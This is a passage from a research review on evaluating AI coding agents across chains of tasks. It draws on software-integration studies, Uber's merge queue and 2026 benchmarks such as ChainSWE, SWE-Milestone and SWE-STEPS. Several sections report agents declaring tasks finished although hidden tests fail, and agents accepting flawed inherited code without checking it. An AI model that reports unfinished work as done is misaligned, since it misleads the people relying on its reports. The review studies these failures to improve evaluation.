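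After Uber introduced the queue, its main branches stayed green. *Slashing CI Costs at Uber* (Williams, Lin and Juloori, 2025) reports that by 2025 more than 4,500 engineers were using the queue and it was handling tens of thousands of changes a month. This took considerable computing resources. In three of Uber's largest repositories, the system averaged between 3.4 and 5.4 builds per change, until a better method of choosing builds reduced this to between 1.9 and 2.6. Williams and colleagues expect the pressure on the system to grow, partly because engineers with AI coding assistants submit changes faster.

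A merge queue also protects later work. A change that fails its tests never joins the main branch, so the next engineer starts from code that has passed them. ChainSWE's sequential mode has no such barrier and keeps the agent's failed fix in the repository for the next task. Uber's rates therefore describe conflicts among changes that each worked alone, and are weak evidence of what happens when someone builds on a change that didn't. Like any other check, a merge queue also lets through errors that no test covers.

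### Evidence that most faults are local

Some of the same studies give reasons to think that interactions are a smaller problem than the interface shares suggest. Basili and Perricone also counted how many modules a programmer had to change to correct each mistake. They treated a misunderstanding as one mistake even if it caused errors in several places. Of the 174 mistakes, programmers corrected 155 (89%) by changing only one module. They concluded that the modules did not depend on each other very much, at least as far as errors were concerned.

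This figure is compatible with the 39% because it describes where errors were repaired, not what they involved. A programmer would fix the cents-and-dollars fault by changing one line in the function that reads the balance, but it is still an interface fault, and both functions had passed their unit tests.

Once someone has found that fault, a unit test can reproduce it. The tester corrects the stub to return 1050 instead of 10.50, and the reading function then fails when tested alone. Many interface faults can be reproduced this way, so an engineer looking back over a list of failures could fairly say that unit tests would have been enough for most of them. Before the failure, though, the tester did not know that the stub was wrong. Running the real components together exposes the error even if no one suspects it. A count of faults that unit tests could reproduce afterwards is useful for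 showing how easily a team can stop them from coming back, but it overstates how many the team would have caught the first time.

Interactions also tend to be simple when they do cause failures. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarizes six studies of programs that included medical devices, a web browser and a NASA database. The researchers counted how many input values had to occur together to trigger each failure. For example, a program might fail only when a file is empty and the user has chosen a certain format. In every study, the most complicated failure needed between four and six values. NIST suggests that testing all combinations of that size would find nearly all faults.

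That is encouraging, given how quickly the number of paths grows in Kaiser and Perry's account. But NIST's figures concern a program's input values, and they may not hold for components or for a series of changes. One of the six studies also used errors that the researchers had planted.

Two pieces of tested work usually fit together. In the three projects Brun and colleagues studied, 91% of the clean merges built and passed their tests. At Uber, 95% of pairs of changes did not conflict, even though the researchers had chosen changes that touched the same parts of the program.

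Nobody can turn these numbers into a general correction for unit-test results, because none of the studies compared a program's unit-test record with how reliably the whole program ran. Uber's conflict rate comes nearest, but it describes two repositories of mobile code at one company. In the merge data, the failure rate was 5% in one project and 34% in another. The studies are good evidence that two changes may fail together after passing their tests separately, but an engineer has very little idea how likely that is until someone runs both changes on the same code.

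## What must be true for the precedent to apply to coding agents

Chained evaluation is the nearest equivalent, for a coding agent, to running two tested changes on the same code. Experience with software integration gives some reason to expect that scores on isolated tasks will be misleading in a similar way, but only if a sequence of tasks resembles a set of components in the relevant respects.

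### Tasks as components

The analogy matches the parts as follows.

| In a program | In a sequence of agent tasks |
|---|---|
| A component | A task |
| Its unit tests | The hidden tests for that task |
| Shared state, such as a database | The repository |
| A stub | The reference patches for the earlier tasks |
| An integration test | Chained evaluation |

The most important condition is that reference patches play the same role as stubs. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own programs, notes that replacing the agent's code with a reference solution between tasks would remove "the causal chain from early decisions to later degradation". *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deliberately removes this chain in an isolated version of its tasks, to separate an agent's skill at each task from the effects of its earlier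 changes, much as a tester uses a stub to find the faulty component.

A reference patch is a correct solution to the earlier task, unlike the stub in the banking program, which did not match what the database held. The patch can be inaccurate only in that it may differ from what the agent would have left there.

The argument that isolated scores overstate how well an agent does in use then has five premises:

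1. Isolated evaluation starts every task from verified code.
2. In use, tasks start from the agent's own code.
3. That code contains undetected failures, meaning tasks the agent reported as done although their hidden tests fail.
4. Later tasks depend on that code.
5. The agent seldom repairs it.

This argument is about mistakes. Correct agent code might also be harder to build on than the developers' code, but that claim needs separate evidence.

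### Does isolated evaluation start from verified code?

Benchmarks that run the same tasks both alone and in a chain check their reference states closely. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. It applies the developers' patches in order and, after each patch, requires the tests for the current task and all earlier ones to pass, except tests of behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) does the same for 280 chains of 20 tasks from 140 Python projects. Only 225 of its 397 candidate environments passed this check at the first attempt.

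The developers' code can still contain faults that no test covers. A more awkward problem is that the later tests were written for the developers' version, which is only one of many correct ones. Suppose the developers of the banking program add a function called `to_dollars` and the agent writes an equally good one called `format_balance`. If a hidden test for a later task calls `to_dollars`, the agent fails for not using a name it was never given. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarking the Residual* that a valid solution to one stage may not fit a later checkpoint built from the reference solution.

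Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains for this reason. In each, a model passed a hidden test when it started from the developers' code and failed the same test when it started from its own. They concluded that the tests depended on details of the developers' earlier work that the task descriptions did not require. Jin and colleagues accept that some failures in ChainSWE may have the same cause. But an agent's own earlier mistakes would produce the same pattern, so someone has to compare the test with the earlier task descriptions to tell which caused the failure.

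### Do agents start from their own code in use?

In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite a collection of 13,000 real coding sessions. Agents wrote virtually all the committed code in 37% of them. Among 8,728 sessions at the researchers' company, Tencent, 43.5% included a follow-up request. In a sample of first follow-ups classified by models, users asked the agent to extend what it had built in 17.9% of cases, added a constraint in 30.1% and clarified a requirement in 19.7%.

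These figures show that people return to an agent's work, but not that they return without checking it. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of delegation by what the user tells the agent after a failed stage:

- At level 1, the user explains how to fix the failure.
- At level 2, the user describes the behaviour that is wrong.
- At level 3, the user only says whether the stage passed.
- At level 4, the user says nothing about earlier stages and gives the next request.

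The agent builds on its own code at every level, but it must discover its own failures only at level 4. Until recently, Tencent's internal evaluations of multi-stage work covered only the first three levels. A merge queue would also stop any failure that the project's tests can detect.

The premise therefore holds for only some ways of working. A chained benchmark that gives no feedback measures level 4, so its scores are a poor guide for a programmer who reviews every change.

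### Does the agent's code contain undetected failures?

Agents do test their work. Cuadron and Gupta examined 55,487 tasks that ten models had submitted as finished. The agents had run tests before submitting 97% of them, but 8.6% of all the submissions failed the hidden tests for their task. The failure rate was 8.3% among submissions that followed a passing test run, so a pass on the agent's own tests was almost no evidence that the work was right.

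A second agent might catch what the first one missed. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 1,090 wrong implementations to review, each paired with a correct one by the same author. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three rejected more of them but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

All of these figures depend on the hidden tests being correct. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken is a good reason to doubt that they are. If a test is wrong, the agent's code may contain no mistake to carry into the next task. Cuadron and Gupta had one model label the cause of 4,787 failed tasks, then had a second model rerun the 1,733 that the first had left unexplained or attributed to the benchmark. The second model attributed 795 failures, about 17% of the 4,787, to a test that was stricter than the task description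 or conflicted with it.

That 17% is a rough figure, because no person checked the labels and two models chose the same label only 55% of the time in an earlier comparison. However, 4,614 of the 4,787 tasks were passed at least once from a correct starting state, so nearly all of them were possible, and most of the recorded failures are probably real.

Even a low failure rate can matter. An agent that fails one task in 20 will on average leave one failure in a chain of 20 tasks, and every later task will start from faulty code unless the agent repairs it.

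### Do later tasks depend on earlier ones?

Peng and colleagues contrast two large jobs. The first is a hundred unrelated renamings, where a mistake in one does not affect the others. The second changes how a program organises its data, then the code that stores the data, then the interface other programs use to request it, and finally those programs. The second job has fewer steps, but an error in an early step can spoil every later one.

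Most benchmark chains are closer to the second job. In Pan and colleagues' sequences, 145 of the 200 later tasks extend, modify or rely on behaviour that an earlier task introduced. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, 73% of the later tasks use a function, class or module that an earlier task introduced, though only 29% use one from the task immediately before. A failure may therefore cause no harm until several tasks later.

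A simpler measure, the share of later tasks that change a file an earlier task also changed, gives a much higher figure of 98%. This is weak evidence of dependence because the projects are small. A typical project has 28 files at the start of its chain, so 20 tasks would almost certainly change some of the same files.

Benchmark designers also look for related tasks, so dependence is more common in their benchmarks than in a random list of requests. Jin and colleagues discarded sequences whose patches did not overlap. Wang and colleagues at Tencent first tried splitting single feature requests into stages, but the stages were largely independent, so they searched project histories for successive extensions of the same feature. Cuadron and Gupta took consecutive changes without selecting for overlap, and their 73% is probably the best guide to ordinary work, at least in small Python projects.

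All these counts come from the developers' patches. They show that a task uses earlier work, but not that it uses the part the agent got wrong.

### Do agents repair what they inherit?

Only 14% to 33% of the hidden tests that began to fail during Cuadron and Gupta's chains ever passed again, depending on the model. Agents seem to be much worse at finding their old mistakes than at fixing them. Wang and colleagues kept one continuous conversation through all the stages of a feature, so the agent had a record of what it had done, but in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, it never noticed the earlier error. It noticed in 50 stages and repaired the error in 34 of those. Models assigned these labels, but a human who checked 60 of them agreed with 56.

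But nobody had asked the agents to look at old code. Each request in a chained benchmark describes new behaviour, and Cuadron and Gupta told the agent to work only on the current request. A careful programmer given the same instruction might also leave old code alone.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) largely answer this objection with an experiment in *SWE-Residual*. They collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task finished although the task's hidden tests still failed. They then gave the leftover work to five other agents with the original request, without mentioning that the first attempt had failed, so the missing behaviour was part of what the new agents had been asked to deliver.

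In the cases that involved code repositories, the inherited work looked nearly complete, with the median case already passing 98.4% of the hidden tests, but every agent succeeded less often than it did on the same tasks from a clean start. In 59% to 88% of failed runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the beginning, although the same agents passed most of those tests from a clean start. Li and colleagues call this "acceptance bias" because the agents accepted the existing work without comparing it with the request.

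The agents in this experiment inherited another agent's work on the same task, whereas an agent in a chain inherits its own work on an earlier task. The agents in the experiment had a clearer reason to check what they inherited but did not check it, which makes the low repair rates in chains easier to believe.

### Where the analogy is weak

Unlike a component, an agent can examine the state it receives and correct errors in it. The function that prints the balance cannot detect that the database holds cents, but an agent can open the saving function, see how it stores amounts and correct the statement page before adding the new warning. An inherited error therefore makes a later failure more likely but does not guarantee it, and the size of the increase has to be measured for each agent.

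The agent also wrote the earlier code, while two different programmers wrote the mismatched banking functions. An agent that prefers to store money in cents may well do so again in the next task, so its own work could fit together better than theirs. Earlier work can even complete a later task in advance. Pan and colleagues found that in 10 of the 647 cases where the agent's earlier code was sound, it already passed the tests for the next task.

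Agents also vary from one run to the next far more than most programs do. Pan and colleagues ran the first task of each sequence twice from identical code. One agent solved 43 of the 100 first tasks in one set of runs and 50 in the other. The average difference across all the agents they tested was only 1.8 percentage points, but with a single run of one agent, it is easy to mistake random variation for a real effect. Cuadron and Gupta made eight attempts at every chain for this reason. The average attempt completed 51% of the chains, while 71% were completed in at least one of the eight.

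Finally, an integration test checks a program that people intend to use, whereas a benchmark measures the agent that wrote the program. The touchdown fault in the Mars Polar Lander mattered because NASA was going to fly that program. When an agent fails a chain, the evaluator discards the code and keeps only a success rate, which is meant to predict how the agent will do on other projects. One failed integration test is enough to show that a program needs fixing, but one failed chain is very little evidence about an agent. To show that isolated scores mislead, an evaluator has to find a difference between success rates on isolated and chained tasks.

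### Why whole-chain success falls even when nothing gets harder

The difference between an agent's success rate on single tasks and its success rate on a whole chain is the wrong measure of the effect of chaining, because the chain's rate is lower even when the tasks don't affect each other. Peng and colleagues imagine an agent that must make four unrelated repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time. Because it has four chances to fail, it completes all four only 0.8⁴ of the time, or about 41%, even though no repair has become harder and no mistake has affected another repair.

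Tasks in a real chain may affect each other, but a version of the same multiplication still holds:

P(all tasks pass) = P(task 1 passes) × P(task 2 passes, given that task 1 passed) × … × P(task n passes, given that all earlier tasks passed)

If a task passes only when its hidden tests pass and nothing that worked before breaks, this product is strict whole-chain success. Each factor describes an agent that has passed every earlier task. Once the agent fails a task, the whole chain counts as a failure, so the score would be the same even if that failure made every later task impossible.

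The rule covers only failures that the hidden tests detect. In the banking example from the SWE-bench discussion, the agent switched storage to cents but didn't update the monthly statement, and no test detected the error. That task counts as a pass, so a failure it causes in the next task does lower strict whole-chain success.

For each model, Cuadron and Gupta calculated how often a chain with no failures so far had its first failure at the next task. They assumed this rate stayed the same for all 20 tasks and multiplied the resulting per-task success rates to predict strict success. They predicted 56.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, and 28.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, the worst. The actual figures were 55.7% and 27.5%. The rates came from the same chains they were used to predict, so the close match mainly shows that the risk of a first failure stayed fairly steady along the chain.

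Multiplying an average isolated score is riskier. Suppose an agent passes every task in one project and 90% of the tasks in another. Its average is 95%, which predicts that it will complete 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of 20-task chains. But it would complete every chain in the first project and 12% of those in the second, for an average of 56%. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying within each chain first and averaging afterwards. In practice, chains differ a great deal. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 46 of Cuadron and Gupta's 280 chains, and no model completed 44 of the others.

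### A model with clean and broken code

A small model separates the effect of multiplying pass probabilities along a chain from the damage a failure does to later tasks. Suppose an agent works through 20 chained tasks in one repository. The code is clean until the agent fails a task, then stays broken because the agent never repairs anything. The agent passes each task with probability 0.95 when the code is clean and q when it is broken.

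The chance that task k starts from clean code is 0.95ᵏ⁻¹, so the chance of passing it is:

0.95ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.95 + (1 − 0.95ᵏ⁻¹) × q

On average, 12.8 tasks across the chain start from clean code and 7.2 from broken code. The table gives the results for three values of q.

| Success from broken code (q) | Strict whole-chain success | Mean per-task success | Success on task 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
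| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

When q is 0.95, broken code does not reduce the chance of passing later tasks. The agent passes 95% of tasks but completes only 36% of chains, and this 59-point gap comes entirely from multiplying the pass rates of the individual tasks. When q is 0.40, a failure more than halves the chance of passing each later task. Per-task success falls to 75%, but strict whole-chain success is still 36%.

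An evaluator who measured that 0.75 success rate in a chained run and raised it to the twentieth power would predict that the agent completes about 0.3% of chains. This prediction is about a hundred times too low, because the 0.75 includes tasks that began after the chain had already failed. Predicting how often the agent completes a chain requires multiplying only the success rates of tasks that start from clean code.

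Real agents sometimes repair their mistakes, which the model doesn't account for. Repairs can improve ordinary whole-chain success, which depends only on whether the chain is complete at the end, but not the strict score. On Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the ten models averaged 51% by the ordinary measure and 39% by the strict one.

Peng and colleagues propose comparing the success rate on a whole chain with the product of the success rates on short, separate stages. If the four-repair agent completes the whole job only 10% of the time, rather than the predicted 41%, multiplying the stage rates doesn't fully explain its failures. They call the natural logarithm of the ratio of predicted to observed success the horizon residual, which here is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. Failure to recover from an early mistake, one of the possible causes they mention, can't explain the shortfall, because the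 41% already assumes no recovery. In the two-state model, strict success matches the prediction exactly, so the residual is zero even when q is 0.40. The residual can show that later tasks became harder while the agent was still succeeding, but it doesn't capture the damage done by a detected failure.

### Comparisons that can show dependence on state

A chain score lower than a task score is therefore not by itself evidence that later tasks depend on the state the agent leaves. Jin and colleagues call their own chain score "less diagnostic" for a similar reason, since one missed bug is enough to fail a chain.

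Better evidence comes from giving the same agent the same task from different starting states. Three are useful:

- the reference state
- the agent's own code, when it passes all the earlier tests
- the agent's own code, when it contains an inherited error.

If the agent does worse starting from its own passing code than from the reference state, correct agent code is harder to build on, or the tests favour the developers' version. If it does worse starting from code with an inherited error than from passing code, the error is making the next task harder. An evaluator who compares the reference state only with whatever code the agent left will measure both effects together.

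Pan and colleagues run every later task from both the developers' code and the agent's own code. They then separate the cases in which the agent's code had already failed an earlier test from those in which it had not. The agent had more trouble with some projects than with others, so the two groups contain tasks of different difficulty. Within each group, however, the same tasks are run from both starting points. Cuadron and Gupta instead produce passing agent code deliberately, by letting the agent retry each earlier task until its hidden tests pass.

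Comparing tasks that follow a failure with tasks that follow a success is less reliable, because some stretches of a project are harder than others. An agent that fails two tasks in a row may have met two hard tasks. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing agents that passed the previous stage of a feature with agents that failed it, all on the same next stage. But the agents that failed are probably weaker on average, which could account for some of the difference.

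The conditions being compared must also match in other ways. Peng and colleagues point out that 20 separate runs may give an agent more total time and more retries than one long run, and that a fresh conversation removes old text that might distract it. An evaluator who resets the repository and the conversation together cannot tell which reset changed the results. Pan and colleagues start a new conversation for every task in both conditions and keep the model, instructions and limits the same, so only the code differs.

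## The same tasks from a clean repository and from the agent's own code

Three benchmarks from 2026 run the same tasks both from a clean repository and from the agent's own code. *SWE-Milestone* appeared in March and covers large changes to seven open-source projects. In April, *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWE-STEPS, which chains pull requests from six Python projects. Jin and colleagues published their ChainSWE results in July.

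| Benchmark (2026) | Models | Tasks passed, reference state | Tasks passed, agent's own code | Whole chains, reference state | Whole chains, agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainSWE, July | Average of 7 | 58.9% | 36.5% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| SWE-STEPS Mini, April | Average of 5 | 54.3% | 40.0% | 10.7% | 12.0% |
| SWE-STEPS Lite, April | Average of 2 | 50.0% | 31.2% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| SWE-Milestone, March | Strongest of 12 | Score over 80% | Score of 38.0% | – | – |

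Mini and Lite are subsets of SWE-STEPS with 15 and 50 chains. Their averages come from adding up the published counts. In the reference-state column, a chain is complete if the agent passes every task in the chain separately. SWE-Milestone gives partial credit, so its two scores are comparable only with each other.

Per-task success fell by 14 to 22 percentage points in the first three rows, while whole-chain success barely changed. On the Mini set, it rose from 8 to 9 completed chains out of 75.

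### Why whole-chain success hardly falls

Jin and colleagues built ChainSWE from six existing SWE-bench-style datasets. They sorted each project's bugs by date, joined neighbouring bugs whose patches applied cleanly in order, and replayed the developers' patches to check that the tests passed. This produced 100 chains with 304 bugs from 54 Python projects. All but three chains have exactly three bugs.

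Seven models each attempted every chain with three ways of managing the conversation text. Per-task success fell in all 21 combinations. GPT-5.5 had the smallest relative drop, from 69.1% to 49.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest, from 48.4% to 25.0%.

The loss occurred on the second and third bugs. On the first bug, both forms start from the same code, and the models averaged 55% in one and 56% in the other. Starting from the reference state, they averaged 63% on the second bug and 65% on the third, so the later bugs were no harder in themselves. Starting from their own code, they averaged 35% on the second bug and 22% on the third.

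Agents fixed the third bug less often from their own code than from the reference state, and most of the difference comes from chains in which they had already failed an earlier bug. From the reference state, they fixed the third bug in about 65 of every 100 chains and completed about 20, so about 45 chains had a third-bug fix despite an earlier failure. From their own code, they fixed the third bug in about 22 chains and completed 17, so only about 5 did. Chains with an earlier failure therefore account for about 40 of the 43 lost fixes.

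Under the product rule, further losses in a chain that has already failed don't lower whole-chain success, so the small drop from 20% to 17% reflects only losses among agents with no recorded failure up to that point.

SWE-STEPS has the same pattern, though agents completed too few chains for the chain counts to be strong evidence on their own. On the Lite set, two models passed 276 of 552 pull requests in isolation and 172 in sequence. They completed 6 of 100 chains in isolation and 5 in sequence.

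### When one failure counts more than once

In ChainSWE, at least 65 of every 100 chains run from the agent's own code had a failure before the third bug. Agents fixed the third bug in only about 5 of those chains, a success rate of about 8%, compared with 65% from the reference state. A drop this large is surprising for bugs that share some code but need different fixes.

Part of the difference in scores may come from how the tests work. The pass-to-pass tests for a later bug are those that passed in the developers' version, where the earlier bugs had already been fixed. If the agent missed an earlier bug, some of those tests may already be failing when it starts on the next one. The agent can then fix the new bug correctly and still receive no credit.

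In one of Jin and colleagues' cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to fix three bugs in the same file of a Python library for describing data formats. For the second bug, it wrote a script to reproduce the problem but never edited the file. It could fix the third bug when it started from the reference state. When it started from its own code, several "previously passing" tests failed because the second fix was missing. If those tests cover the second bug, the agent lost credit twice for one mistake.

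The second loss matters to anyone who needs a working program, because the program is still broken. But it doesn't show that the third bug became harder to fix. An evaluator can distinguish the two losses by reporting the results of the new bug's fail-to-pass tests separately.

The size of ChainSWE's drop is also uncertain because its published figures are inconsistent. An appendix breaks the results down by source dataset, and weighting the six sources by their number of chains gives about 57% from the reference state and 49% from the agents' own code, a drop of about 7 points. The headline figure for the agents' own code, 36.5%, can't be an average of these six results because it is below the lowest of them, 37.2%.

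The failure analysis agrees more closely with the appendix than with the main results. For one of the three configurations, it lists 663 failures among roughly 1,360 second and third bugs, while the main results imply about 900 failures. Success fell in all six source groups, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size could be anywhere from about 7 to 22 points.

### Recall and precision in SWE-Milestone

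SWE-Milestone was first called EvoClaw, and both names refer to the same 98 tasks. The paper's page at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has the old title, but the abstract there uses the new name.

Each task is a milestone, a group of commits that achieves one development goal. In one milestone, the agent must move a project to a new version of its database library. AI agents sorted the commits between two releases of each project into milestones and worked out which milestones depended on others. The reference patches average 570 lines across 27 files, and the projects use five programming languages.

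In the chained form, the agent works through a queue of written specifications in the same repository throughout. Submitting a milestone unlocks the milestones that depend on it. The evaluator tests a copy of the repository separately, so the agent can keep working.

The scoring separates new features from damage to old ones:

- Recall = fail-to-pass tests fixed ÷ fail-to-pass tests required
- Precision = (tests fixed + 1) ÷ (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

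"Tests broken" means pass-to-pass tests that now fail, and the added 1 prevents division by zero. A milestone's score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

Suppose a milestone has 10 fail-to-pass tests. The agent fixes 8 of them and breaks 40 of several thousand existing tests. Its recall is 0.80, its precision is 9 ÷ 49, or 0.18, and its score is 0.30. On the next milestone, it again fixes 8 of 10 and breaks nothing new, but the 40 tests are still failing. Because they passed in the reference version, they count as broken again, and the score is still 0.30. In isolation, the same work on the second milestone would have a precision of 1 and a score of 0.89.

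The example helps explain the benchmark's best-known result, that recall keeps growing while precision levels off. Both are running totals over a project. Total recall rises in an almost straight line, so agents implement new features about as well late in a project as early on. Total precision flattens because later milestones add very little to it. This is a sign of worsening results, since steady precision would also produce a straight line.

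Each milestone's recall is measured on its new tests, whereas a broken test counts against every later milestone that includes it until it is fixed. *SWE-Milestone* traced the failures of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that inherited failures and tests that no longer ran made up a growing share in later milestones.

Precision is also very sensitive to broken tests. The average milestone has 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests, and four of the seven projects average three or fewer fail-to-pass tests. An agent that fixes one test and breaks nine has a precision of 18%, even if thousands of others still pass. Compilation errors can make the damage look even larger, because one faulty line may stop a whole group of tests from running.

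Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest chained score, 38.03% with the OpenHands harness and 36.29% with Claude Code. In the Claude Code run, its recall was 56% and its precision 38%. The largest gap between isolated and chained scores was in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library with over 22,000 pass-to-pass tests per milestone, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% isolated and 21.1% chained.

Few milestones passed every test. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share, at 13.37%, and most of these milestones came early. The conference page's summary for general readers wrongly describes this figure as the share of projects, rather than milestones, fully completed.

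The isolated scores of over 80% partly reflect how the researchers wrote the specifications. An AI agent drafted each one from the developers' patch. Human annotators then gave the draft to a strong coding agent, looked at the tests the agent failed, and added details it could not have inferred. After several rounds, leading models typically scored 80% to 90%. This is a sensible way to ensure that every milestone is possible, but it also raises the isolated scores above what an agent would get from ordinary, less complete instructions. The annotators also ran the tasks as a chain and filled gaps that appeared only there, so they did not tune the specifications for isolated use alone.

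### Editing too little and editing too much

Jin and colleagues compared the agents' earlier patches with the reference patches to see why the agents failed on later bugs. They use "overshoot" for patches that change too much and "undershoot" for patches that change too little.

One example of overshoot comes from Amaranth, a tool for designing hardware. The developers' patch for one bug changed four files. The agent also rewrote three unrelated files, and the next bug involved two of those. All eight tests for that bug failed.

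The example of undershoot comes from MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging. The developers changed five files, but the agent edited only the two that the issue named. The agent later made the correct change for another bug, but a test still failed because it relied on the changes the agent had not made to the other three files.

Whether the agent made a mistake in MONAI is debatable. If the issue gave no reason to restructure the other files, a careful programmer might also have changed only two. The later test would then require a change that only the developers knew about. Cuadron and Gupta removed chains from their benchmark for this reason, while Jin and colleagues accept that it may explain a small portion of their failures.

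When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a single shared file, the cause was about nine times as likely to be failing to edit a file that needed changing as making an unnecessary edit. But comparing which files were edited doesn't show whether the edits were correct. In *SWE-Milestone*, a reviewing model attributed about 57% of the failures traced in Claude Opus 4.6's work to logic errors, where the agent changed the right part of the program but made the change incorrectly.

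Jin and colleagues also counted how often an agent fixed a bug from the reference state but failed to fix it from its own code. These cases, which they call chain errors, made up 318 of the 663 later failures, or 48%. Some are probably due to chance, since an agent's results vary from run to run. In 40% of the chain errors, existing tests failed. In 34%, the agent produced no usable patch or the tests could not run, and in 25%, the new bug remained but nothing else broke.

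### Separating the conversation from the code

ChainSWE also runs each chain a third way to isolate the effect of the conversation, giving the agent its own code and the full conversation from earlier bugs. Average per-task success was 36.9%, compared with 36.5% when each bug began with a fresh conversation. GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%, and the other six models stayed within about two points on average. Jin and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation can't undo damage already in the repository. It could still help an agent find the damage, but few models seem to have used it that way.

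These histories were short, so the result provides little evidence about a chain of 10 or 20 tasks. In the basic configuration, an agent's longest input averaged about 64,000 tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word) with the earlier conversation and 48,000 without it.

In SWE-STEPS, which has chains of 3 to 11 pull requests, the conversation seems to have done more harm. The sequential form keeps one conversation throughout the chain, while the isolated form starts a new one for each request. Shastry and colleagues had a model classify the 45 failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Mini set. In 20 (44%), the agent was working on an earlier request instead of the current one. In one case, it was asked to fix a fault in how pandas, a data-analysis library, reads nested data. It saw test results from the first request in the chain and implemented that request again, leaving the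 fault in place.

An agent can make this mistake even if all the code it inherits is correct. A score that includes such failures therefore overstates how much an agent's performance drops when it builds on its own code.

Shastry and colleagues also ran a second harness, Aider, and tried restarting the conversation after each pull request. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 38.5% of the fail-to-pass tests in isolation, 21.4% in one long conversation and 37.8% with restarts. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini passed 24.3%, 7.2% and 20.8%. On these figures, most of the apparent drop in pass rate from chaining came from continuing the same conversation. The figures need confirming, though, because the paper prints identical project-by-project results for the runs with restarts and for a different experiment.

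SWE-Milestone keeps one conversation in its chained form and has no version that restarts it, so the gap between its chained and isolated results combines the effects of the code and the conversation. The harnesses summarise old text when the conversation grows too long. Remembering the project had some benefit, since agents in the middle of a sequence typically needed about 17% fewer turns than on the same milestones in isolation. Near the end, turns rose sharply for some agents as they reworked earlier code.

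### Feedback, extra tests and the choice of projects

SWE-STEPS gives an agent up to three attempts at each pull request. After a failed attempt, the harness runs the scoring tests and returns the error messages. This happens in both forms, so it does not bias the comparison, but it changes what the comparison measures. The agent knows about a failure before it moves on, as it would at the second of Wang and colleagues' four levels of delegation. The result suggests that chaining can lower scores even with feedback, but it is weak evidence about undetected failures, the kind of failure the argument by analogy concerns.

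Agents in SWE-STEPS also receive the names of the functions that the tests call, so they can't fail just for choosing a different name. But the sequential form is stricter in that tests from earlier pull requests still apply, so an old failure may count against new work, as it may in ChainSWE.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the project and the model. Across the five models on the Mini set, agents passed 217 of 400 pull requests in isolation and 160 in sequence. SQLGlot, a program that translates database queries, accounted for a quarter of the pull requests but 34 of the 57 lost passes. Without it, the success rate fell only from 56% to 48%. Losses were less concentrated in the larger Lite set, where SQLGlot accounted for 23 of 104, and the success rate still fell by about 18 percentage points without it.

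Shastry and colleagues put the overestimate at up to 20 points. On the Mini set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell slightly more than that, from 66.25% to 43.75%, but GPT-5.2 Chat fell only from 56.25% to 48.75%. The ICML version of *Beyond Isolated Tasks* renames the framework SWE-STEP and keeps the 20-point figure. Both versions also test a setup in which the agent receives all the requests at once. Per-task success in that setup averaged 37% on the Mini set, but the setup changes how the agent receives the work as well as the code it starts from.

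The two forms of ChainSWE also differ in which tests the agent has. For the reference state, the harness applies the developers' patches for earlier bugs along with their tests, which the agent can read and run to learn how the earlier code should behave. An agent working from its own code has only whatever tests it wrote itself. Some of the gap could come from lacking this information, and adding the same tests to both repositories would show how much.

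Jin and colleagues also kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, fixed more than half of its bugs from the reference state. This removed chains that would have failed because the bugs were too hard, but it favoured bugs that are easier to fix from that state, and no similar step favoured bugs that are easier to fix from an agent's own code. The effect is probably modest because Qwen3.7-Max was not one of the seven models in the results, so its lucky successes would not carry over to them.

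### Scores for newer models

All three papers tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. SWE-STEPS tested GPT-5.2 Chat and Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-Milestone tested models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and ChainSWE included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Chaining should lower better models' scores less because they fail less often. In ChainSWE, agents failed to fix 44% of the first bugs, so nearly half of their second bugs started from code with a known failure. A model that fails 5% of first tasks would start only 5% of its second tasks that way. Even if each failure did as much harm, the gap between isolated and chained scores would be much smaller over three tasks, though it could be large again over 20.

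Newer models appear on the SlopCodeBench leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, an AI training-data company. In late 2026, it listed strict solve rates over 196 stages of 16.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 14.3% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents in that benchmark always extend their own programs, so there are no scores from a clean repository for comparison. The low rates could mean that building on their own earlier code makes the stages much harder for agents, or that the stages are hard from any starting point.

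## What an undetected failure does to the tasks that follow

ChainSWE, SWE-STEPS and SWE-Milestone compare building on the developers' code with building on whatever code the agent left behind, so they can't separate the harm done by earlier mistakes from any difficulty of building on correct agent code. FeatureArc (Wang and colleagues, October 2026) and BOBA-Bench (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) focus on the mistakes. In both benchmarks, the agent never learns that it has failed a task.

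### How BOBA-Bench works

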